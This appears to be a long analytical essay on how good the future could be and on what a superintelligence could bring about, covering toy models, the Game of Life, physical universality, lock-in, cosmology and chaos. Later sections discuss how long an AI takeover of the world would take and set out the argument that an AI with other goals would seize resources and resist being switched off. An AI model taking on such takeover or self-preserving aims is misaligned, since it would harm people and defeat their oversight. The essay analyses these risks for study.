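MacAskill and Moorhouse put this kind of fragility on a numerical scale. Extinction has a value of 0, and a best feasible future, at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, has a value of 1. A near-best future is one above 0.9, and a "mostly-great" future is one above 0.5. They assign the values in between by comparing a future with a gamble. For instance, a future has a value of 0.3 if it is exactly as good as a 30 per cent chance of the best feasible future and a 70 per cent chance of extinction.

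This makes their thesis bold. If a happy and peaceful world scores below 0.5, a 50-50 gamble between the best feasible future and extinction is better than getting that world for certain. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that this isn't intuitively obvious. They add that taking the gamble might be wrong even if its expected value is higher, because it would impose an enormous risk on other people.

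"No Easy Eutopia" describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion very happy people, who are free to live as they like on a restored Earth or beyond it, with no war and little animal suffering. Most readers would probably call that a success, but it could still fall far short of the best possible future. If value grows with the number of good lives, a galaxy full of them could be worth billions of times more than a single solar system. If people own digital minds and treat them like any other software, most minds could be much worse off than they might have been. Philosophers also disagree about what makes a life go well. If only pleasure matters, lives full of friendship and achievement may waste resources that could have supported far more bliss. But a world of pure bliss would lack almost everything of value if friendship and achievement matter in themselves. The inhabitants might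 never notice what they had missed, especially if they could engineer their own desires to fit what they had.

To show how separate flaws combine, MacAskill and Moorhouse treat the value of the future as a product of independent factors. Suppose there are ten, such as freedom, diversity and the treatment of digital minds, and each gets a score between 0 and 1, with every score equally likely. The average score is one half. Because the factors are independent, the expected product is the product of the averages:

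(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024, or about 0.1 per cent of the maximum

If value were the average of the ten scores instead of their product, the expected result would be 50 per cent. The product is lower because one bad score greatly reduces it. In an example from MacAskill and Moorhouse, five scores are between 0.87 and 0.99 and the sixth is 0.03. Their average is 0.78, but their product is only 0.021. If all ten scores were equal, each would have to be about 0.93 for the product to reach 0.5, and about 0.99 for it to reach 0.9.

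The result depends heavily on the assumption that the ten factors are independent. If they always had the same score, and that score was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the expected product would be 1/11, or about 9 per cent, which is more than ninety times the figure for independent factors. The truth is probably somewhere in between, since a society wise enough to treat digital minds well is more likely than most to get other moral questions right.

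The figure of 0.1 per cent also depends on comparing the average future with one that scores a perfect 1 on every factor, which practically never happens in the model. Only about one future in ten thousand has a product above 0.11. If a future with a product of 0.11 is the best feasible one, as MacAskill and Moorhouse's definition implies, the average future has about 0.9 per cent of its value, which is still small but nine times the original figure. MacAskill and Moorhouse present the product as a toy model, and nobody has measured the factors or shown that value multiplies. On a moral view that adds up separate goods, a serious flaw in one place wouldn't cancel what people had achieved elsewhere.

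In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warns that a future with a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible value may sound barren or hollow when it is not. Our own world with all the harm and pain removed might achieve only a tiny fraction of the value of a great future, yet most people would be delighted to live in it. Someone who mainly wants AI not to kill everyone can accept all of *No Easy Eutopia* and still think their target is fairly wide.

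### Narrow targets that evolution and engineers have hit

In *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a near-best future need not be extremely unlikely, even if very few possible futures qualify. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, and only a tiny fraction of possible genomes produce an animal with working wings. Yet flight evolved more than once and powered flight is now widespread, because natural selection favoured animals that flew well and engineers were trying to build machines that could fly.

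Failure is easier to recognise in building aeroplanes than in pursuing a near-best future. An aeroplane that can't fly stays on the ground or crashes, and its designers can try again. A society that had adopted the wrong theory of wellbeing might not notice its mistake, because everyone in it could be satisfied. To reach a near-best future, people would need to aim for it and have some way to correct mistakes.

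One possible source of the aim is moral agreement. Most people might come to the correct view of what makes a future good and want to act on it, perhaps with help from superintelligent advisers. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is unlikely. People with different values agree today on health and wealth partly because these are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone has plenty of both, someone who values pleasure above all and someone who values the satisfaction of desires will want increasingly different things. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare them to people who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions and are close together after ten metres, but could be very far apart after a hundred miles.

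They think trade is more promising. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia, and a smaller group wants as many happy lives as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority could have the other reachable galaxies, and each side would get a future close to the best it could imagine. This works only if some people with the right values have bargaining power and nobody gains more by making threats.

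MacAskill previously put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1 per cent of what it could be. Some of these arguments raised his estimate closer to 10 per cent, and after analysing them in more depth he settled on 5 to 10 per cent.

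## Could a superintelligence bring about nearly any future it aimed at?

The broadest argument that a superintelligence could do this comes from David Deutsch, a physicist at Oxford. In a passage from *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), reproduced in the newsletter post *Travelling at the speed of light*, he claims that every conceivable transformation of physical objects falls into one of three groups. Some, such as sending a message faster than light, never happen because the laws of nature forbid them. Some, such as hydrogen gathering into stars, happen by themselves. The rest, such as turning air and water into a tree or raw materials into a radio telescope, happen only where the necessary knowledge exists, in genes or in brains.

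Deutsch argues by contradiction. Suppose that no law of nature forbids a certain transformation, but technology could never achieve it, whatever anyone knew. That permanent failure would be a testable regularity in nature. He holds that every regularity has an explanation, which must be a law of nature or follow from one. The laws would then forbid the transformation, which contradicts the assumption. Everything the laws allow is therefore achievable with the right knowledge, and a superintelligence that could get whatever knowledge it lacked could bring about any future they allow.

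Another newsletter post, *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism*, raises the worry that this is a tautology, since of course people can solve a problem if they know how. It answers that Deutsch is denying that any barrier exists besides the laws of physics. That is a fair defence, but the claim is still weaker than it sounds, because Deutsch is talking about what an agent can do in a given time with given resources. The laws can therefore rule out a future just because the agent has too little energy or time. We would still need to work out what the laws imply for an agent starting from present conditions to know whether it could achieve a particular future.

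Even if each permitted future has some recipe, a single agent might not be able to follow all the recipes. A machine that could is called a universal constructor. John von Neumann based the idea on Alan Turing's universal computer, which can run any program. *Origins of Life* (2017) describes it as an open problem whether true universal constructors can exist even in principle. It treats our technological civilisation as an approximation to one, since people launch satellites and produce technetium, an element that hardly occurs naturally on Earth. Deutsch (2012), in *Constructor Theory*, proposed rebuilding physics around which transformations are possible and which aren't. But *Tests of constructor theory* (2026) still offers only an expectation, not a proof, that those principles imply simpler machines could build a universal constructor.

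### A smiley face in the Game of Life

Claims about which futures an agent could bring about are easier to test in a toy world with simple laws. In 2021 Alex Flint posed a puzzle he calls the control question, set in Conway's Game of Life. The Game of Life is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all update together according to a fixed local rule. Each cell is on or off and has eight neighbours. An on cell stays on if two or three of its neighbours are on, and otherwise switches off. An off cell switches on if exactly three of its neighbours are on.

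These rules produce gliders, which are small patterns that reappear one cell further along a diagonal every four steps. Hobbyists use streams of gliders as signals. Wolfram's *What Can We Learn about Engineering and Innovation from Half a Century* describes patterns that calculate prime numbers, emulate a general-purpose computer, and emulate Life itself, using a 499 by 499 block of cells for each emulated cell. If a computer program can be a superintelligence, Life could in principle contain one.

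Flint imagines a grid of 10³⁰ by 10³⁰ cells. A player chooses the starting state of a 10²⁰ by 10²⁰ corner without seeing the other cells, which are set at random. The player's goal is to make the whole grid look as much as possible like a giant smiley face after 10⁶⁰ steps. The corner covers only one part in 10²⁰ of the grid, but 10⁶⁰ steps is enough time for a glider to cross the grid more than 10²⁹ times. Flint suggests that the player might succeed by building an AI in the corner, with sensors and a way to grow.

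Life also shows how hard it can be to get the right knowledge, even when everyone knows the laws perfectly. Hobbyists found the first glider gun, a pattern that fires a glider every 30 steps, in 1970. Wolfram reports that they didn't find one that fires every 15 steps until 2024. He thinks there was often no way to predict which patterns exist without searching for them. A superintelligence would search faster, but it might still have to search.

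### How many futures can the player choose between?

Life is deterministic, so the starting state of the whole grid fixes its state after 10⁶⁰ steps. The corner has 10⁴⁰ cells, each on or off, which gives 2^(10⁴⁰) possible settings. For any particular surroundings, each setting leads to one final state, so the player can produce at most 2^(10⁴⁰) final states. The grid as a whole has 10⁶⁰ cells and 2^(10⁶⁰) possible states. The share within the player's reach is therefore at most

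2^(10⁴⁰) / 2^(10⁶⁰) = 2^(10⁴⁰ − 10⁶⁰)

Subtracting 10⁶⁰ from 10⁴⁰ gives almost exactly −10⁶⁰, so this share is practically the same as a single state out of all of them. The limit holds however intelligent the player is, and would hold even if the player could see the surroundings first. Some states are also unreachable because no earlier state leads to them under Life's rules.

Wolfram mentions a conjecture that fifteen carefully placed gliders are enough to build anything that gliders can build at all. This would not get around the limit, because the gliders' positions would have to encode the design, and a longer design needs more room. Inside Flint's corner, fifteen gliders have at most about 10⁶¹⁸ arrangements, enough to specify about 2,050 bits.

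So it is false that an agent who starts with a small part of such a world could bring about nearly any exact state of the whole. The claim could still be true of coarse descriptions. Suppose we divide the grid into square blocks and specify only whether each block should be mostly on or mostly off. With N blocks there are 2^N possible pictures, and the player could have a setting for every one of them only if N is no more than 10⁴⁰. That allows a picture of 10²⁰ by 10²⁰ pixels, each a block of 10¹⁰ by 10¹⁰ cells. A recognisable smiley face needs perhaps a few hundred pixels. The count doesn't show that any of these pictures is achievable, but it doesn't rule them out, or rule out particular exact states with short descriptions, such as the one in which every cell is off.

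"People living in this culture" is a coarse description too. Specifying what every molecule in one human body is doing would take something like 10²⁸ bits, whereas a million books about a people's language, stories and farming methods, at ten million bits each, come to 10¹³ bits. An AI that wanted Icelandic-speaking shepherds around a thousand stars would have no reason to care which molecules went where. The claim about reach makes sense if "nearly any future" means nearly any future that somebody could describe.

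The player's task is easier in the Game of Life than it would be under real physics in one respect, because many different states of the game lead to the same next state, so disorder can disappear without a trace. The known laws of physics seem to be reversible at the smallest scale, which means that two different exact states never turn into the same one.

Suppose that Flint's grid followed a reversible rule instead. For any one setting of the corner there are 2^(10⁶⁰ − 10⁴⁰) possible surroundings, and each must lead to a different final state. For the player to succeed nearly every time, the target must include nearly all of those final states, so its share of all possible states can't be much less than 2^(−10⁴⁰). In Yudkowsky's terms, a player who controls 10⁴⁰ cells can exert at most about 10⁴⁰ bits of optimisation power on random surroundings. If a clear smiley face requires half the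 grid to have no more than a tenth of its cells on, then drawing it takes more than 10⁵⁹ bits, so no setting of the corner could do it reliably.

People can build cities under reversible physical laws because their surroundings are far from random. Sunlight and fuel let them put some matter in order while other matter becomes more disordered. A superintelligence would also need such sources of order, so the futures it could bring about would depend on how much order was available at the start as well as on its intelligence.

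### Rivals and debris

Richard Kennaway, a reader of Flint's puzzle, found surroundings that defeat every possible player. The opposite corner holds a copy of the player's corner, rotated by 180 degrees, and every other cell is off. The whole grid then looks the same upside down, and it always will, because Life's rules treat all directions alike. A smiley face looks different upside down, so the grid can never become one.

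A similar problem arises if the grid contains an equally capable agent that wants to draw a frowning face. At least one of the two must fail, and making them both more intelligent won't change that. For the same reason, if two superintelligences could exist at once and want incompatible things, then not every superintelligence could reach nearly any future.

Flint revised the question so that the player only has to succeed in 99 per cent of possible surroundings. This mostly removes rivals, because a random grid is very unlikely to contain one. Any given pattern of n cells should appear about 10⁶⁰/2ⁿ times in the grid, so it is likely to appear only if it has fewer than about 200 cells. That is roughly the size of a 14 by 14 square, and nobody knows of anything like an agent that small.

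The revision makes the puzzle fairer but less realistic. An AI on Earth would start out surrounded by billions of people, armed governments and probably other AIs. Even a yes to the revised question would only be evidence about an agent with no serious rivals. If the AI had rivals of similar strength, the outcome might be a compromise that none of the parties had aimed at.

The player would still have to clear away debris before drawing anything. A random region of Life soon settles into what hobbyists call ash, a scattering of small patterns that stay still or blink, and one stray cell can break most machines in Life.

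In *Life inside the game of life*, a discussion on a hobbyists' forum, one contributor tried to clear the grid by firing gliders along a single line. Firing one every 200 or 1,000 steps seemed to work, and some runs cleared a path 10,000 cells long, but firing one every 30 or 100 steps seemed not to work. At one glider every 200 steps, it took about 20 gliders to lengthen the path by one cell. A single gun clearing the whole grid at that rate, one cell at a time, would need about 4 × 10⁶³ steps. The player would therefore need thousands of guns working at once, and probably a machine that could build more of them.

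A path one glider wide is too narrow for building much. The same contributor thought that alternating between two neighbouring lines would widen it, but added in January 2015 that further experiments had shown otherwise. He warned that his tests were informal and the results varied a lot by chance. Some debris absorbs gliders, and some collisions start a growth that creeps back towards the gun. Another contributor pointed out that a self-copying machine wouldn't need a foolproof method, because the number of machines would still grow if the method failed less than half the time.

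Flint's puzzle revived interest in the problem. After new experiments in October 2021, the hobbyist Dave Greene thought a workable way to clear ash looked much more likely than it had a year earlier, though nobody had fully proved that one would work. He thought such a method might let a very slow machine draw the face more than 99 per cent of the time.

Flint conjectures that any pattern with this much influence over its surroundings would have to perceive, think and act much as an AI does. One of the hobbyists disagrees, arguing that ash is statistically the same everywhere, so a method that clears one patch should clear them all, and the player could build it into the corner from the start. If no such method exists, an AI in the corner couldn't clear the ash either. This argument seems right for random ash, but intelligence would be more useful in surroundings that vary or resist.

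### Worlds where any region can take any state

A precise version of "anything can be turned into anything" comes from the physicist Dominik Janzing. Janzing (2010), in *Is there a physically universal cellular automaton or Hamiltonian?*, calls an automaton physically universal if someone could make any change to any finite region just by setting the cells outside it and waiting. Let c be the region's contents at the start and f the desired change. Then for every f there must be some surroundings e and some number of steps t such that

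contents of the region after t steps, starting from c and e = f(c), for every possible c

The same surroundings have to work for every c. Otherwise the player would have to inspect the region before choosing them, and Janzing argues that this inspection should also happen through the world's own laws.

Physical universality is more demanding than being able to produce any pattern. Suppose an automaton only moves every cell's state one place to the right at each step. The player can put any pattern in a region by writing it further to the left and waiting for it to arrive. But the automaton can only move patterns, so it is not physically universal.

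Life isn't physically universal either, although it can run any computer program. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, explains why in a blog post titled *A Physically Universal Cellular Automaton*. If the region contains a single cell that is on, deep inside an area where every other cell is off, that cell turns off after one step. No machine outside can ever detect that it was on, so none can make the result depend on it. Reversible rules avoid this problem, but some allow impenetrable walls, and no machine outside a box sealed by such walls can change what is inside.

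In *A Physically Universal Cellular Automaton*, Schaeffer (2014) built the first automaton that passes Janzing's test. Its particles move diagonally and interact only when exactly three of them meet in a block of four cells. Left alone, they all fly out of any region in four clouds. The player places other particles outside the region to meet these clouds and record their contents. These outside particles then act as a computer that runs the rule backwards to find what the region originally held, applies the desired change, and works out which particles to send back. Those particles converge on the region and leave it in the chosen state. The time required grows only moderately with the size of the region and the difficulty of the calculation.

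*A One-Dimensional Physically Universal Cellular Automaton* (Salo and Törmä, 2015) later extended the result from a grid of cells to a line. *A Physically Universal Turing Machine* (2020) proves that Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can have an adapted form of the property.

These results show that consistent laws can allow complete control over any finite region. They are less informative about an AI that starts small, because the player in Janzing's definition controls the surroundings, and for most changes the surrounding cells that matter far outnumber those in the region. Flint's player has the opposite task of controlling a huge grid from a tiny corner. Aaronson adds that Schaeffer's construction is extremely sensitive to noise. He doesn't know whether our universe is physically universal, and says the answer would probably depend on how one adapts the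 definition to quantum mechanics and gravity.

Aaronson likes the concept because it separates the power to compute from the power to act. In some toy worlds, a computer could search for counterexamples to a famous conjecture about prime numbers but couldn't detect stray particles bombarding it, let alone protect itself from them. A superintelligence could exist in such a world and have almost no influence on its future. Our world is clearly easier to control than that, since people already mine, farm and build on much of the Earth's surface.

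### Keeping the future in place

If the people or the culture are supposed to last, the target state has to be maintained after it is reached. Janzing proved that in a physically universal automaton, no finite device can hold a region in a chosen state forever. Suppose some device could hold the region in that state from step t₀ onwards, whatever the rest of the grid contained. Because the automaton is physically universal, some setting of the remaining cells will swap the region's contents with those of an equally large region more than t₀ cells away. Information travels at most one cell per step, so the swap finishes after t₀. The first region then contains whatever the second one held at the start, which could be anything, so the device can't guarantee the chosen state.

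Janzing and Wocjan (2017), in *Does universal controllability of physical systems prohibit thermodynamic cycles?*, calculated how many cells must be set in advance to preserve information in Schaeffer's automaton. To restore a single bit n times, the player has to set at least n/4 − 1 cells, or 249,999 cells for a million restorations. In an automaton with impenetrable walls, a finite box can protect its contents forever without further resources, but then nobody outside can alter them. Janzing and Wocjan see a general conflict between controlling a system and isolating it. If an agent's surroundings can rearrange anything, they can also rearrange what the agent has built. It is still unknown whether every physically universal automaton requires this many cells for storage.

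Constant repair might still preserve something for a very long time. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI would make it technically feasible to preserve a detailed set of values, and institutions that competently pursue them, for millions and perhaps trillions of years. Human institutions drift partly because their members die and are replaced by people who see things differently. An AI could store its goals digitally in many places, compare the copies regularly and correct any that had changed.

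A calculation shows how effective error correction can be. Suppose an AI keeps 41 copies of every bit, each copy has an independent 1 per cent chance of flipping in a year, and once a year the AI resets all the copies to the majority value. A bit is lost only if at least 21 copies flip in the same year, which has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻³¹. If the description of the AI's goals is 10¹⁵ bits long, the chance of losing even one bit in a billion years is about 1 in 4.5 million.

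The weak point is the assumption that the copies fail independently. A design flaw, a war or a clever saboteur could corrupt most of them at once. If the chance of such an event were only one in a billion each year, the description would have about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a billion years, and adding more copies wouldn't help. To protect against shared failures, the AI would need to vary where and how it stores its goals, and have some way to stop anyone who wants to change them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider an institution that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up and equip to defend itself, so they assume that the institution has already dealt with its rivals.

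Another objection is that a perfectly preserved text can still change its meaning in practice. Instructions written in the 21st century might not say whether a new kind of digital mind counts as a person. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest storing whole minds as well, so the institution could restart one and ask what it thinks. But its answer might depend on who briefed it about the intervening million years, and how. This problem seems more serious for a goal like "a good future by our standards" than for "keep some humans alive", which leaves much less to interpret.

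## What do physical and practical limits rule out?

According to Deutsch's argument, an agent with the right knowledge can do anything that the laws of physics permit with its time and resources. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) puts the sunlight that the Earth intercepts at about 2 × 10¹⁷ watts. A human body at rest uses about 100 watts, so even perfect farming couldn't keep more than about 2 × 10¹⁵ people alive on that sunlight, roughly 250,000 times the present population. Conservation of energy therefore rules out some futures, but they are far from anything most people hope for or fear.

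An agent needs a source of order, such as sunlight, because under the second law of thermodynamics the total entropy of an isolated system doesn't fall. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, by the physicists Touchette and Lloyd, gives a version of this law for controllers. If a controller lowers a system's entropy without first measuring the system, the entropy of the controller and its surroundings must rise by at least as much.

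A civilisation can't outlast its sources of order. Some proposals for surviving forever need structures that grow without limit, which Ord thinks the expansion of the universe would prevent. But few people's hopes for humanity depend on its lasting forever, and the smallest stars should burn for trillions of years.

### How much of the universe is within reach?

Nothing travels faster than light, and the space between distant galaxies is expanding at an accelerating rate, so most of the universe is permanently out of reach. Ord calculates that a signal sent from Earth today could eventually reach galaxies that are now up to 16.5 billion light years away. He calls the region within that distance the affectable universe. It contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5 per cent of those in the observable universe.

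The affectable universe loses about three galaxies a year, or one part in five billion. An agent that waited a million years before setting out would therefore lose about 0.02 per cent of what it could have reached, and one that waited a billion years would lose about 20 per cent. After about 150 billion years, it could reach only the few dozen galaxies that gravity binds to our own. Ord warns that these figures assume the standard model of cosmology, in which the universe's expansion keeps accelerating, and would need to be redone if that model turned out to be wrong.

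Spacecraft might travel very far, though not as far as light. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes a hypothetical swarm of solar collectors around the Sun, built from the planet Mercury. The collectors power launchers that fire probes directly at every galaxy in range. Each probe carries a rocket to slow it down on arrival and a 30-gram machine that can copy itself from local materials.

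| Launch speed, as a share of light speed | Type of rocket for slowing down | Bright galaxies within reach | Time for the collectors to gather enough energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | Nuclear fission | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| 80 per cent | Nuclear fusion | 762 million | 6 hours |
| 99 per cent | Antimatter | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

These times depend heavily on each machine weighing 30 grams. With a 500-tonne machine, the fusion launches would take 11,400 years of the collectors' output. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that people will eventually be able to automate any task and copy anything that happens in nature, such as an acorn growing into a tree that makes more acorns. They say it is much easier to show that physics allows such machines than to estimate when, how or whether anyone could build them. Their calculation is good evidence that energy isn't the obstacle to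 spreading through the universe, but it doesn't show that anyone could build the machines.

The speed of light also limits what an agent can do with places it has already reached. If it wants a reply, it can signal only half as far, and so cover only an eighth of the volume. An AI on Earth would wait five million years for an answer from the Andromeda galaxy, which is 2.5 million light years away. It couldn't supervise anything there, so it would have to send machines that shared its goals and would keep them.

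Settling a thousand star systems with Icelandic-speaking shepherds would be a much more modest project. The thousand nearest systems lie within roughly 50 light years, so a ship travelling at half the speed of light could reach any of them in about a century. A small probe couldn't carry people, so it would have to grow or build them on arrival from stored information, which nobody knows how to do.

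### Where will the pinball go?

An agent may be able to reach something and still be unable to predict what it will do. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that chaos limits what any intelligence can predict, because small uncertainties in a chaotic system grow exponentially. Weather simulations are fairly reliable for a few days, but after about ten days they are less accurate than a guess based on the local climate.

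Heninger and Johnson's article is part of an AI Impacts investigation that includes a worked example about pinball. A ball bounces between three disks on a flat, frictionless board. Each disk has a radius of 2 cm, and the gap between any two disks is 5 cm. The player tries to launch the ball so that it keeps bouncing between the disks for as long as possible, and doesn't touch it after launch.

Suppose the ball starts slightly to one side of where the player intended, on a parallel path. Because the disk is round, it then strikes the surface at a slightly different angle. If b is the distance by which the path misses the disk's centre, and θ is the angle between the path and a line perpendicular to the surface, then b = R sin θ. A small error db in the position therefore changes θ by db/(R cos θ). The bounce doubles this change, and the two paths spread apart as the ball crosses the gap to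 the next disk. Since cos θ is never more than 1,

new error ≥ (2L/R) × old error = 5 × old error

After 12 bounces the error has grown by a factor of at least 5¹², or about 240 million. If it began at 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom, it is now at least 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball that should have hit the next disk in the centre could miss it completely.

AI Impacts claims that Heisenberg's uncertainty principle prevents anyone from starting the ball more precisely than this. That seems too strict for something as heavy as a pinball. For an 80-gram ball moving at a metre per second, the uncertainty principle would let us predict about 22 bounces. But this correction reinforces the main point, because a launch ten million times more precise adds only ten bounces.

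Outside influences can also limit prediction. *The Structure of Opacity* (2025), a personal essay on the limits of superintelligence, cites a calculation by the physicist Michael Berry about molecules colliding in a box of gas. He found that the gravity of a single electron at the edge of the observable universe would be enough to make the molecules' paths unpredictable after about fifty collisions.

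Some properties of chaotic systems are still predictable. Nobody can calculate where one molecule of a gas will be in a minute, but the pressure is easy to predict. Heninger and Johnson accept that the statistics of simple chaotic systems are often predictable, but add that in more complicated systems the statistics can change unpredictably too.

### Steering what nobody can predict

The pinball calculation applies to a ball that nobody touches. AI Impacts acknowledges that professionals mostly keep the ball away from the chaotic part of the board by catching it on a flipper, then aiming for a ramp that scores points and sends it back to the flippers. AI Impacts still counts the unpredictability as a ceiling on ability, because a player who can't predict the ball among the disks can't plan to do well there.

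Critics reply that we can't infer a player's highest possible score from the number of bounces. They seem right, because a player who keeps the ball away from the disks doesn't need to predict where the disks would send it. Similarly, people can't predict whether it will rain on a given afternoon next year, but they can build roofs that keep them dry if it does.

Frequent small corrections can also replace a long forecast. Suppose the player had a camera accurate to 0.1 mm and could nudge the ball after every bounce. An error of 0.1 mm would grow to about 0.5 mm by the next bounce, when the player would measure the ball's position again and correct its course. The ball could then stay between the disks indefinitely, even though the camera is a million times less precise than the launch that gave 12 bounces. The rules of the game forbid these corrections, but those rules don't apply to an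 agent in the real world.

Touchette and Lloyd proved a limit on how much such corrections can achieve. They measure uncertainty about a system by its Shannon entropy, H, which is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify its state. An open-loop controller acts without measuring the system, and a closed-loop controller measures it first. If ΔH is the amount by which a controller reduces the entropy, then

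ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I(X;C)

Here ΔH(open) is the most uncertainty that any open-loop controller could remove with the same available actions. I(X;C) is the information, in bits, that the controller's state C carries about the system's state X. Each bit of information therefore lets the controller remove at most one extra bit of uncertainty.

Their simplest example is a system with two states, 0 and 1, and a controller that can only leave the state alone or flip it. If both states are equally likely, a controller that doesn't look can't make either one more likely, so ΔH(open) is zero. A controller that sees the state can flip every 1 and leave every 0. It gains one bit of information and removes one bit of uncertainty. If its sensor is right only 90 per cent of the time, it gains about 0.53 bits, and the system ends up at 0 in 90 per cent of cases. The remaining uncertainty is about 0.47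 bits, so the controller has removed about 0.53 bits, exactly the amount it gained.

Open-loop control can sometimes achieve a lot. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, give the example of a hand brake, which works the same way whatever the car is doing. Shaking a pendulum's pivot up and down fast enough will hold the pendulum upright, and doing so doesn't require knowing which way it is leaning.

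In a chaotic system, a controller that can't damp the chaos has to keep gathering information. If the uncertainty grows by a factor of 2^λ at each step, the controller needs at least λ bits per step to keep the uncertainty from growing. For the pinball, λ is log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits per bounce, and greater intelligence wouldn't reduce it. *Fundamental Limits of Controlled Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2020) makes the same point about related information-theoretic limits, which apply to any stabilising controller that can't see the future, including one that learns.

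These results exclude futures such as a village in which every conversation for the next thousand years follows a script. An AI that wanted this would need to measure and correct the villagers constantly, because each small departure from the script would lead to others. An AI that only wanted the village to survive would need far less information, because the villagers would do most of the correcting themselves. They keep their bodies at the right temperature, find food when they are hungry and mend the roof when it leaks. The AI might need to act only against unusual threats, such as a drought or an invading army.

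Heninger and Johnson suggest that chaos in the brain might also protect people from manipulation, because unpredictable people are harder to control. This unpredictability could well prevent precise control of one person over many years, especially if that person can break off contact. It is much less reassuring about large-scale influence. Fraudsters already succeed without knowing how any particular victim will respond, because they can try thousands of people and adjust what they say as they go.

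### Slow experiments and missing data

*The Structure of Opacity* (last edited May 2026) applies similar doubts to more ordinary problems. It argues that some need only a better idea, and that a superintelligence would probably be very good at solving those. Others need expensive experiments, records that nobody kept, a long calculation with no shortcut, or agreement among people who want different things. Often the only way to find out whether a shortcut exists is to look for one.

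Medicine is one of the essay's main examples. Of about 11,000 known human diseases, only around 600 have an approved treatment. Much of this gap exists because the science is unfinished, and greater intelligence could help with that. But a drug acts on a whole body over time, and even complete knowledge of the molecular rules might not be enough to predict its effects, so someone has to give it to patients and wait for the results.

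How much slow experiments would delay a superintelligence depends on whether they can run at the same time. If each trial takes two years, an AI with enough patients and clinics could test a hundred independent treatments in two years. But if it needs the result of each trial to design the next, ten trials take twenty years. Better design can reduce the number of steps, but it can't show what a drug does to people after two years if nobody has taken it for that long.

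Institutions also cause delays. Regulators withhold approval, landowners refuse to sell, and voters reject plans that experts like. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days in January 2020, but regulators didn't authorise it until December, after large trials. An AI that cared about patients would accept much of this delay, while one that didn't could skip any test it didn't need to be confident that its own plan would work. So practical limits weaken the hope that a well-meaning superintelligence would quickly cure every disease more than they weaken the fear that a hostile one would do serious damage.

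A broader answer to the essay is that an AI can get what it wants without answering every question, as long as it answers enough of them and does so better than whoever opposes it. In chess, the essay's own example, nobody has found a compact formula for perfect play, and a large neural network that chooses moves without searching ahead still falls short of the engine that trained it. Even if perfect play is out of reach for everyone, chess engines have been good enough to beat the best human players for many years.

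This answer is convincing about the upper limits on an AI's abilities, but weaker about how long a takeover would take. A chess engine plays by known rules and has practised on millions of games. An AI that tried to take control of the world would be doing it for the first time, with some equipment it had never tested and against opponents who could cut its power. If it needed years to build factories and run experiments, people would have that long to notice and respond. Perhaps none of the practical limits makes a takeover impossible, but they could still determine whether anyone has a chance to stop it.

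### Losses that nobody could reverse

None of these limits rules out a future with people. About eight billion people are alive now, so the laws of physics permit human life, and the Sun will supply energy for billions of years. Nobody has built a settlement around another star, so the evidence that those are possible is weaker, but no known law forbids them.

Whether an agent can bring about a future with people also depends on what is left when it starts. As *The Structure of Opacity* puts it, a superintelligence "cannot recover bits the world no longer contains". A living culture can continue for as long as people pass it on. But if an AI killed everyone who belonged to it and destroyed every record, no later AI could restore it exactly, however intelligent, because too many different cultures would fit the remaining evidence.

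The laws of physics seem to be reversible, which suggests that the information would still exist somewhere, but that wouldn't make it recoverable. Some of it would be in light that had already left the Earth, and nothing launched afterwards could catch up with that light. The rest would be in tiny movements of air, soil and water, and working backwards from those would run into the pinball problem. The same geometry applies in reverse, so someone who finds the ball and measures its position to within an atom's width can't work out where it was much more than 12 bounces ago.

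When a loss is less complete, how much can be recovered depends on the records. In the late 19th century, people began to revive Hebrew as an everyday language, with the help of an enormous body of texts and an unbroken tradition of prayer and study. The last fluent speakers of Tasmania's Aboriginal languages had died by the early 20th century, leaving word lists and a few recordings of songs. Their descendants now have a revived language, palawa kani, but its makers had to combine words from several of the original languages because too little of any one had survived.

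Whether a loss is permanent also depends on which target someone cares about. A human genome takes up about a gigabyte, so a future AI with stored genomes and the right technology might be able to bring back biological humans after extinction. They would be new people, and their culture would resemble the old one only as far as the records allowed. The people who had died would still be dead, unless someone had somehow copied their minds beforehand.

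The records would take up very little room. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that a gram of diamond, using two kinds of carbon atom as ones and zeros, could hold about 5 × 10²² bits. That is enough for all the data in the world, by an estimate they cite, plus a 100-terabyte map of the brain connections of each person in Britain. Maps for everyone alive today would fit into about 130 grams. But nobody can make such a map of a human brain, and nobody knows whether the connections alone would be enough to recreate a person.

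Even a small risk of permanent loss adds up over time. Suppose a culture has a 1 per cent chance of being destroyed in each century. If nobody could ever restore it, it would have about a 37 per cent chance of surviving for ten thousand years, and that chance would keep falling towards zero. If people had a 50 per cent chance of restoring it in each century after a loss, it would exist about 98 per cent of the time in the long run.

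## Would an AI with some other goal leave humans in the future?

The usual argument that it wouldn't has three steps, and none of them depends on the AI disliking people.

1. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more energy, matter and computing power, so an AI has reason to acquire them even if its goal has nothing to do with people.
2. People use the same resources, and they might also switch the AI off or change its goal.
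3. People can live only in a narrow range of conditions, which are rarely the best conditions for anything else. An AI that rearranged the Earth for another purpose would probably take it outside that range.

An AI could use the atoms in people for something else, as Yudkowsky famously remarked, but that is a weak reason to kill anyone. All human bodies together weigh about 5 × 10¹¹ kilograms, less than a ten-trillionth of the Earth's mass.

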